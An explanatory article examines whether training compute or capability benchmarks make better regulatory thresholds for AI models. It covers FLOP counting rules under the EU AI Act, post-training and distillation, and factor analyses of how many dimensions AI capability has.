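# Training compute and capability benchmarks as regulatory metrics: dimensionality and durability

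## Regulatory metrics, thresholds and the claim made for training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In 2023, governments began to use it as a legal threshold, applying extra duties to models trained with more than a stated number of operations. The main alternative is a score on a capability benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models.

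A measurable threshold is hard to avoid in regulating advanced AI. Lawmakers worry that general-purpose models could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but a statute that simply put duties on "dangerous models" would leave developers unsure whether it applied to them, and regulators would have to argue each case. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the drafting into five questions: which risks the rule should counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to some feature of those models, at what value the risk begins, and what developers above that value must do.

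A metric is the quantity that a rule measures, and a threshold is the value of the metric at which legal duties begin. In the EU's AI Act, the metric for the most advanced general-purpose models is training compute, and the threshold is 10^25 operations. Compute serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for risk, which is hard to measure.

Regulators in other fields also set thresholds on quantities that are not themselves harms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. In AI regulation, thresholds on computing power, revenue and expenditure, all of which companies can count, are the more common kind, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

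### What the two metrics count

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular architecture. Training uses data to adjust the parameters step by step. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, currently mostly on floating-point numbers (the form in which computers store decimals), so the usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

FLOP measures the total number of operations, but people often confuse it with speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold in a week would take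 about 53,000 A100s. A real training run would need more, because chips run below their peak speed during training.

Benchmarks measure how many tasks a finished model gets right. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. BIG-Bench contains 204 tasks on a wide range of topics. Each yields a numerical score that people can compare across models. In red-teaming, by contrast, testers probe one model in depth for particular abilities or flaws, and the results are harder to compare.

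### From operations to harm

Training compute is only indirectly related to the risk that regulators care about. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. All three correlations are imperfect, and they fail for different reasons.

Loss is the error in a model's predictions. It falls in a regular way as training compute grows, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. In the simplest form the law is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b). Pistillo and colleagues recount that OpenAI fitted such a law to smaller models and predicted the final loss of GPT-4 with high accuracy. But the constants hold only for a given architecture and training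 method, and the developer must also increase data and parameters in the right proportion. A developer with a better algorithm reaches the same loss with less compute. The laws also only summarize past runs, and they could stop holding.

Capability means what a model can do, such as solve a coding problem or pass a licensing exam. Lower loss usually improves capability, though unevenly. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, a pattern known as inverse scaling, and on some of those tasks the usual trend returned at still larger scale. Capabilities can also seem to appear suddenly, partly because some scoring methods make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 11% of such problems, and one that does so 95% of the time will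 solve about 60%.

This link weakens further when developers improve a model after its first large training run, which they can do by fine-tuning it on narrower data or teaching it to use tools. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the gain from current methods is equivalent to that from 5 to 30 times more training compute, though the methods themselves use far less computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the compute of that first run, called pre-training, as its example of how a proxy can become misleading, because reinforcement learning and the computing power used while a model answers have both grown in relative importance since lawmakers first adopted the measure.

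The risk a model poses depends on circumstances outside the model as well as on its capabilities. The same cyber skills do more damage where there are many competent attackers, and less where defenders use them to fix weaknesses first. Institutions that handle emergencies well reduce the harm. Risk also depends on how developers distribute a model and how widely the economy adopts it. The number of training operations does not measure either, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives as a reason why training compute has limited power to predict risk.

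Imperfect correlations at each step from compute to risk can make the overall correlation weaker still. If, for illustration, each of the three correlations were 0.8 and the errors at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. This helps to explain why Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They describe its correlation with risk as its most important feature and perhaps its most controversial one. Sara Hooker had disputed that correlation in a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, which they answer.

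### An initial filter

Because compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler would use it only as an initial filter, a cheap first test that selects models for closer examination but does not determine what safeguards they need. On their account, the cruder the proxy, the less costly and easier to lift the duties attached to it should be. A company whose model crosses a compute threshold might have to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and, as a precaution, protect it against theft. The evaluation results should then determine which lasting safeguards the model needs, and the company should be able to drop a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary.

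In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use compute as an initial filter to select models, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for additional safety measures. Risk estimates would be the ideal basis for such decisions, but they are still too unreliable to settle them, so the paper mainly uses them to help set the capability thresholds. On this view, whether compute or capability is the better metric depends on its purpose, and the two compete directly only as the initial filter.

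More sceptical writers reach a similar view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a cheap first screen. *Beyond Training* (2026), which is mainly about what happens after training, still treats them as a useful pre-screen.

Errors still matter when the compute threshold is used only as an initial filter. A harmless model above the threshold means some testing and paperwork for its developer, but a dangerous model below it may get no further scrutiny unless the law gives the regulator another way to reach it. The threshold's limited role is therefore a good defence against the objection that it covers too many models, but a much weaker one against the objection that it misses dangerous ones.

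Practical properties weigh heavily in the choice of a filter, and here compute has real advantages:

- Developers can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. A benchmark score has to wait until there is a model to test, which is too late for any duty that concerns the training itself, such as guarding against theft.
- It is cheap to calculate. Serious capability testing takes considerable effort, and researchers disagree about how to do it.
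- Outsiders could check it without seeing the design of the model, because the companies that rent out computing power already keep records of chip-hours for billing.
- It is hard to game. A developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a particular benchmark score and keep the underlying ability.

Outside checks on training compute are possible, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it reviews rely on figures that companies report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them.

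Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate computing costs of about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26. These figures rest on an optimistic assumption about chip rental prices and exclude staff. A high threshold therefore exempts most universities and small firms, at least until computing gets cheaper.

### The claim and the argument around it

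Heim and Koessler make the claim about dimensionality and durability in one sentence, under "easily measurable" in their list of useful features of training compute. They write that "Training compute also is unidimensional and durable, unlike other metrics". They add that many other metrics, such as the quality and type of training data, have several dimensions, and that others, such as capability benchmarks, may quickly become outdated.

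In this sentence, Heim and Koessler say that benchmarks may become outdated, not that they are multidimensional. They cite no evidence for either half of the sentence, which is understandable for a passing remark but leaves much to check.

A metric is "unidimensional" if it can be expressed as one number, so that any two models can be ranked. This makes it attractive to lawmakers. If training model A took 3 × 10^25 operations and training model B took 8 × 10^24, A is above the EU's threshold and B is below it. If A is better at chemistry and B is better at hacking, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts before the models can be ranked, and that decision is open to dispute.

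Combined with the case for an initial filter, the sentence suggests a wider argument for preferring compute to benchmarks:

1. Training compute is one number.
2. Capability is not one number, because models can be strong in some areas and weak in others.
3. Training compute stays measurable in the same way over the years.
4. Benchmarks do not stay useful, because models outgrow them.
5. Training compute therefore makes the better initial filter.

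The sentence does not itself state that capability is more than one number. An MMLU score is a single number, as is a FLOP count, but the ability for which both are proxies may still have many dimensions. Using a single number obscures how to weigh chemistry against hacking, which may be acceptable in a first screen but would be much less so in a decision about safeguards.

Nor does the conclusion follow from the four premises alone. A model's parameter count is also a single number, and anyone with access to the model will still be able to count its parameters in ten years. Yet it makes a worse filter, as Heim and Koessler themselves explain, because some architectures add many parameters without a matching gain in capability. A single number that stays countable is convenient, but a metric belongs in a law only if it also tracks risk well enough. The argument therefore depends on the chain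 from compute to risk, which is not among its premises.

### Two senses of durability

"Durable" can describe a measure or a threshold. For example, a luxury car tax passed in 1975 might have applied to cars priced above $10,000. Price would still work as a measure today, because it is as easy to determine as it was then and still distinguishes cheap cars from expensive ones. The threshold would no longer work, because almost every new car now costs more than $10,000. If the law had instead relied on ratings from a car magazine that later closed, the measure itself would have failed, and changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem.

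Heim and Koessler's sentence is about the metric. A metric is durable in this sense if people can measure it the same way years later and it still tells models apart. A threshold is durable if a fixed value, say 10^25 operations, still picks out the models the rule was written for. But Heim and Koessler expect that compute thresholds "will very likely need to be updated over time", because better algorithms get more capability out of each operation and cheaper computing brings more developers over the threshold.

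Mixing up the two senses produces disagreements that are partly about wording. In a 2023 policy paper quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be the best option then available, but also called compute "unlikely to be durable into the future". Its stated reasons were more efficient algorithms and new architectures, which change what a given amount of compute can achieve but not how operations are counted, so its view conflicts with Heim and Koessler's less than it appears to.

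Benchmarks can also fail through saturation, when the best models all score close to full marks. The score then no longer separates those models, and changing the threshold doesn't help, so someone has to build a new test. A compute threshold that no longer picks out the intended models is easier to fix, because the regulator can change the number and keep measuring compute in the same way. But if new architectures, which Microsoft mentions, led models with the same training compute to differ widely in what they can do, no compute threshold would sort them well.

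## Whether training compute is a single quantity

The case for using compute as an initial filter rests on training compute being a single number. Developers have to estimate that number, but someone must first decide which computations count as training, and that decision is harder than the estimate.

### Two ways to calculate it

A developer who knows the design of a language model can use a simple formula:

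C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

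The formula leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked how much this matters for Llama in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and texts of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of it. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the simple formula's result is about 6% too low. The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

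A larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. For a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP using the active parameters, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Using all the parameters gives 5.4 × 10^25, well above the threshold, because it includes arithmetic that never took place.

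The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve, which is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, at 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. The training took 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is the hardest input for an outsider to guess. Erben and colleagues put it at between 20% and 60% for language models, so someone who assumes 50% for a run that achieved 25% will get twice the true total.

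A chip's peak speed roughly doubles each time a developer halves the number of bits used to store each number, so a calculation that applies the 16-bit speed to an 8-bit training run will count only about half the operations. Once the formula uses the right speed, both Erben and colleagues and the European Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision, because a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

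This rule is harder to apply to more radical formats. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that for such models the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. But they get this figure by dividing 6 by about 38, the estimated saving in energy, so it reflects energy more than operations. For a training run the size of Llama's, it would reduce the estimate from 3.8 × 10^25 operations to about 10^24. Literally following the Commission's instruction to count all operations equally would give a result much closer to the original figure. Such designs are still emerging, but it would be worth settling this 38-fold difference before a company depends on the answer.

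For conventional models, the two methods agree fairly well. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and take the geometric mean, which is 1.18 for estimates of 1 and 1.4, though their annex calls for the harmonic mean, which would be 1.17. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25 and belonged above the threshold. That error is small compared with the tenfold gap between the best-known thresholds, and it matters mainly to companies close to a threshold.

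### What goes into the total

Pre-training is only one stage in producing a finished model. Developers then usually fine-tune the model and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. They may train the model partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. They also run many unsuccessful experiments.

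Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They saw no empirical basis for a threshold on the sum of all stages, because scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute. Fine-tuning also usually takes little compute, about 1% of the amount used in pre-training. The largest typical case they knew of took about 14%, though they mention one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, at about 200%. Finally, many companies fine-tune the same base model, often repeatedly, so counting that compute could require a new measurement, and perhaps a new notification, for every version.

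Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, training compute is a wider total. It covers the computation for any work meant to make a model more capable before its release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data as well as pre-training.

In 2025 Erben, Heim and colleagues proposed a count that is wider than pre-training but narrower than the recital. They include any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, and any that produces training inputs tailored to the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second part is needed. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training the network on that move took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. They exclude the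 computation used to generate synthetic text that other developers could reuse, because they consider this more like compiling a dataset than training a model.

In its guidelines of July 2025 the Commission set a broader general rule, that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Private synthetic data counts, including the part that developers throw away. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the generation of all 100. The main differences between the three approaches are these:

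| Computation | Heim and Koessler | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted if reusable | Counted, with discarded samples |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted if reusable | Not counted |
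| Training a separate model that scores answers | Not counted | Usually not counted | Not counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

In the same guidelines, the Commission also defines training compute more narrowly for a second test, so one model can have two correct figures under the same law. The count in the table applies when a developer assesses whether a model poses systemic risk, for which the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify which models are general-purpose, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For that test, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts.

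Counts of training compute differ more for models assembled from other models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count 10^25, the compute of the largest component, because the combination mostly reuses abilities that the components already had. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide operations. The Commission counts the compute that went into all the combined weights, which comes to 10^26.

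Detailed rules also make the count harder to check. Chip records cover everything that ran, but they cannot separate jobs that count from jobs that do not if both ran on the same chips at the same time. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation and therefore advise against excluding specific techniques, although this advice is in tension with their own list of exclusions.

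### Reinforcement learning and the 1% figure

The argument that later stages are too small to matter was a good one for the models of 2024. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on examples took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. The share was larger for DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ege Erdil, whom Erben and colleagues cite, estimates that post-training took about 20% of the model's compute budget. That is about 25% of pre-training compute, the baseline Heim and Koessler used, and clearly above their 14%.

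DeepSeek's R1 is a single case. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of such reasoning models to have shared detailed information about how it divided its compute. They say they probably would not have anticipated the shift a year earlier.

An extra 25% does not change much by itself, because it puts a model over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if pre-training took between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If reinforcement learning grew to equal pre-training, the affected range would start at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a count of pre-training alone would miss half the total. That difference would be far more than 1%, but still smaller than the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and the 10^26 FLOP that the US government adopted in 2023.

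Some of the other arguments for counting only pre-training have weakened. Re-measuring every version fine-tuned by downstream companies would still be a burden, but a developer's own reinforcement learning takes place before release, on chips whose use the developer already tracks. The argument from scaling laws is also weaker. If later stages supply more of a model's ability, a law fitted to pre-training explains less of it, and the lack of evidence about combined compute is a problem for either count. On the available figures, it still makes sense to ignore small downstream changes, but no longer the developer's own reinforcement learning.

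As a compromise, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track in detail techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks them to. On the estimate above, R1's post-training would be almost exactly at that threshold.

### Equal totals, unequal models

Including reinforcement learning makes the total more complete, but it also combines operations that do different things. Suppose models A and B each took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A's developer used 95% of that for pre-training and 5% for reinforcement learning, while B's developer split it equally. The two models have the same cumulative compute, and both are above the EU's threshold. If only pre-training is counted, A's total is 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP and B's is 6 × 10^24, so only A is above the threshold.

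Neither count shows which model is more capable. Under the scaling law L = a·C^(−b), with b set to 0.05 for illustration, B's loss at the end of pre-training would be about 3% higher than A's, but the law does not cover later training. B might well overtake A in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and so give a clear signal for reinforcement learning, and remain behind in subjects where the signal is poor.

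Experiments confirm that a small amount of later training can have a large effect. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic mathematics problems, using about 2% of the original training compute. Its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68%. With the same illustrative exponent, 2% more pre-training would have lowered the loss by about 0.1%. The comparison favors fine-tuning, since the extra training targeted the skill the benchmark measures, and smaller models still seem less flexible than larger ones across subjects. However, if a regulator is worried about one dangerous skill, a gain in that skill alone may be what matters.

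A broader example is Tülu 405B, a version of Llama that the Allen Institute for AI trained further. One of the later stages trained the model to favor better answers by comparing pairs of responses. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total, and raised its average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call the improvement marginal, which is fair for three points, but the stage used so little compute that rounding would hide it in any compute report.

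Counting each reinforcement learning operation as, say, five pre-training operations would not fix the count, because the right weight would vary. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that succeeds at least occasionally, since otherwise there are no good attempts to reward. The same operations therefore achieve little on a weak model and a lot on a strong one. The right weight would also depend on whether the regulator cared about mathematics, hacking or chemistry. Choosing a weight would lead to the kind of dispute that a single number is meant to avoid.

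### A small model with a large teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can gain some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute, and its total training compute depends heavily on whether the count includes the compute used to train the teacher and generate its outputs.

Suppose the student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, of which a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B wrote 1 trillion. Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher uses about two operations per parameter to write each token, so writing 1 trillion tokens takes another 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer kept only one in ten of the texts the teacher wrote, the writing took ten times as much compute. Training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

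| What the count includes | Total for the student |
|---|---|
| Its own training | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Also the writing of the text it trained on | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Also the writing of the discarded text | 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Also the teacher's training | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The same student can therefore be far below the EU's threshold, just below it or well above it. Under the Commission's rules, its total is 8.8 × 10^24 if the synthetic data are private and 7.2 × 10^23 if they are publicly accessible. The totals differ because the Commission exempts the generation of public synthetic data, which a developer may be unable to tell apart from other public text. The exemption is reasonable for a company that only downloads such data. Read literally, it would also let the company that generated the data cut its count by more than 90% by publishing them, without changing the model.

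Erben and colleagues would arrive at 7.2 × 10^23 in both cases, since other developers could reuse the text. However, they would count the compute used to run the teacher during distillation if it also supplied its probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

The teacher's training is the largest item, and both the Commission and Erben and colleagues leave it out. The argument for including it is that some of the student's ability comes from it. If compute is supposed to indicate capability, a count of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP will be misleading for a model that learned from one trained with 3.8 × 10^25. But including the teacher's training also has odd results. If a teacher had a hundred students, its training would be counted a hundred times, and a student that learned from a few thousand sentences would be assigned as much of the teacher's compute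 as one that learned from a trillion tokens.

Counting a proportional share of the teacher's compute would be fairer, but nobody knows how to calculate it. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a public dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Even with full disclosure, there is no reliable way to convert a student model's improvement into a number of the teacher's operations. Human-written text raises a similar difficulty, since it also contains knowledge that took great effort to produce, but only the operations needed to train on it are counted.

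Leaving out the teacher is therefore the more workable rule, and the price is that compute becomes a poor guide to distilled models.

### Computation after training

None of these totals include inference compute, the operations a trained model uses to answer a request. Yet more inference compute can make the same model considerably better. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, search through possible next steps, or make many attempts and submit the best one. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution, ten independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution in about 97% of cases (1 − 0.7^10), with no additional training compute.

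Whether a computation counts as training or inference depends on its purpose, not its type. During reinforcement learning, a model generates a huge number of attempts, using the same kind of operations as when it answers a customer. Erben and colleagues count those attempts as training because they are used to update the model's parameters. They would also count search or repeated sampling that a developer builds into training.

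Erben and colleagues reply that inference techniques used after release "would be adopted downstream" and so lie outside thresholds aimed at model developers. This is the weaker part of their defence, because many developers also run their models for customers and decide how long a model may reason before it answers. Erben and colleagues themselves name OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length when it receives a request, as a case that blurs the boundary between training and deployment.

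A better reason to leave inference out is that a model has no single amount of inference compute. One user may ask for a quick answer and another may pay for a thousand attempts at the same problem. Total inference compute over a model's lifetime would measure its popularity more than its ability, and nobody could know it before release. A regulator could instead set a standard allowance, such as a fixed number of operations per task, but would then have to decide how many operations at inference are worth one in training. Erben and colleagues accept that a combined measure could be useful in some contexts, but they do not propose one.

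Those who defend counting only training compute can also argue that the count is just an initial filter. Heim and Koessler want the capability evaluations that follow to test a model with its enhancements, to bring out as much of its ability as possible. These tests should include ample inference compute. But a smaller model that falls below the threshold, and is dangerous only when run with a lot of inference compute, may never be tested.

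### A common unit

Training compute is unidimensional in the sense that its parts share a unit. Once everyone follows the same counting rule, a regulator can add up the compute from each stage of training and rank any two models by the total. Heim and Koessler are right to contrast compute with the quality and type of data, which can't be added together because they have no common unit.

But operations from different stages of training can be added into a correct total without being interchangeable, since the same number of operations can contribute more at one stage than at another. The counting rules give each operation a weight of either one or zero, so regulators don't have to decide how much each stage contributes, only which operations to include. That choice changed the total by about 1% for Llama 3.1 405B and by a factor of 65 for the distilled student.

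## How many dimensions AI capability has

A maths score and a biology score have no common unit, so a regulator cannot add them up as it can training operations. One number could still describe a model's capability well if models that are good at maths are nearly always good at biology too. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether this holds by applying principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis, a related method, to large tables of benchmark scores.

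### What it means to "explain the variance"

Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 24 | 34 | 30 |
| B | 42 | 46 | 32 | 40 |
| C | 46 | 54 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 54 | 58 | 68 | 60 |
| E | 76 | 68 | 66 | 70 |

The average on every test is 50. If you guessed 50 for all fifteen scores, the squares of your errors would add up to 3,352, which measures how much the scores vary. If you knew each model's average and guessed that average for all three of its tests, the squared errors would add up to 352. One number per model therefore accounts for about 90% of the variation, which is what researchers mean when they report that one component explains 90% of the variance.

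PCA finds the weighted combination of tests that accounts for the most variation. In this table the best weights happen to be equal, so the first component ranks the models exactly as their averages do. PCA then finds the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, which is 7% of the total. This second component is the biology score minus the average of the other two, and it shows how good a model is at biology relative to its overall level. A contrast between maths and coding explains the last 3%.

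Even a component that explains 90% of the variance in scores can rank models wrongly in one subject. Model E's average is ten points higher than model D's, but D scores higher in biology.

Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden abilities influence the scores, and that the rest of each score is specific to the test or due to chance. It models only the variation the tests share, so its percentages are not always comparable with those of PCA. With either method, researchers must decide how many components or factors to keep. Many use parallel analysis, which keeps only those larger than the ones random numbers would produce in a table of the same size.

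### One large component and some small ones

Early studies disagreed about the number of dimensions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between two of these tests was 0.73, and the general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters.

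In 2024, Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) reports that three components explained about 97% of the variance. These components correlated with benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and programming. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the resulting measure of capability by roughly the same amount (a log-linear relationship).

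All of this work predates the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1, but newer data look similar. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capability index that combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the underlying scores, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance, with positive weights on all its main benchmarks. One other component was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". Epoch estimated missing scores from similar models, which may have somewhat affected the shares of variance.

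Two more recent studies found an even larger main dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. Both studies took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so they confirm each other less than two independent samples would.

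A more lenient rule for keeping factors gives a higher count. Maimon and colleagues, whose 2026 study Zhu cites, found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. A more practical test is whether extra factors help predict scores left out of the analysis. Zhu left out four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, one at a time, and predicted each from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain depended on the statistical method, and the average did better with models based on decision trees.

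Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index, that a single number cannot fully describe capability, although they find that theirs predicts most benchmark scores well. A single number therefore misses some of what general-purpose models can do, but it is easy to overstate how much.

### Why the scores move together

Scores on two tests can be highly correlated even if no single ability determines both. Among children aged 5 to 15, reading scores and long jump distances are correlated because older children do better at both. Newer AI models may likewise do better on many kinds of tests because developers have improved many separate abilities at once.

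Zhu checked this with release dates, which account for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu subtracted the value predicted by release date from each score and repeated the analysis, the leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimated change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard of open models is mostly a proxy for scale. Subtracting the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* covers more than 1,500 models from the same leaderboard and controls for the base model each was built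 from. It arrives at three linked abilities, in which general problem-solving supports instruction-following, which in turn supports mathematical reasoning. Time and scale explain part of the common dimension, but substantial correlation remains after controlling for them.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why models' scores on unrelated tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all of these tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers work to improve each ability. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores.

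The difference matters to a regulator because in a deep world it would be hard to build a model that was expert at hacking and mediocre at everything else. In a contingent world, a developer with the right data could build one, and a regulator could not rely on the correlations on today's leaderboards to rule it out.

Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' spending on training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since they would need that data less if skills transferred freely. But they might buy the data and still get wide transfer from it. Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data to see whether the results correlate with general capability.

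Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this when they adapted three psychological tests for models. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, which fits the deep view. But scores on one part, a set of picture puzzles in which the model completes a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Both figures come from ten models at most, so neither is strong evidence.

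### How the answer depends on the table

PCA results depend on which models and tests are in the table. Suppose we add a sixth model, F, that scores 30 in maths, 30 in coding and 90 in biology. The first component's share falls from 90% to 56%, and the share of the component that contrasts biology with the other subjects rises from 7% to 42%.

The ADeLe Team, who developed a different way of measuring capability, make a related objection. The analysis finds abilities that explain differences between models, so it will miss any ability that nearly all models of a generation have or nearly all lack. Psychologists can tolerate this because the human population changes slowly, but the population of AI models changes every few months. Psychologists also spent decades assembling a sufficiently varied set of tests, while AI researchers mostly use whatever benchmarks are popular, many of them in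 maths and reasoning.

Correlations from small samples are particularly unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the rank correlation between measures from two safety benchmarks for AI agents was −0.64 among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 among eighteen models.

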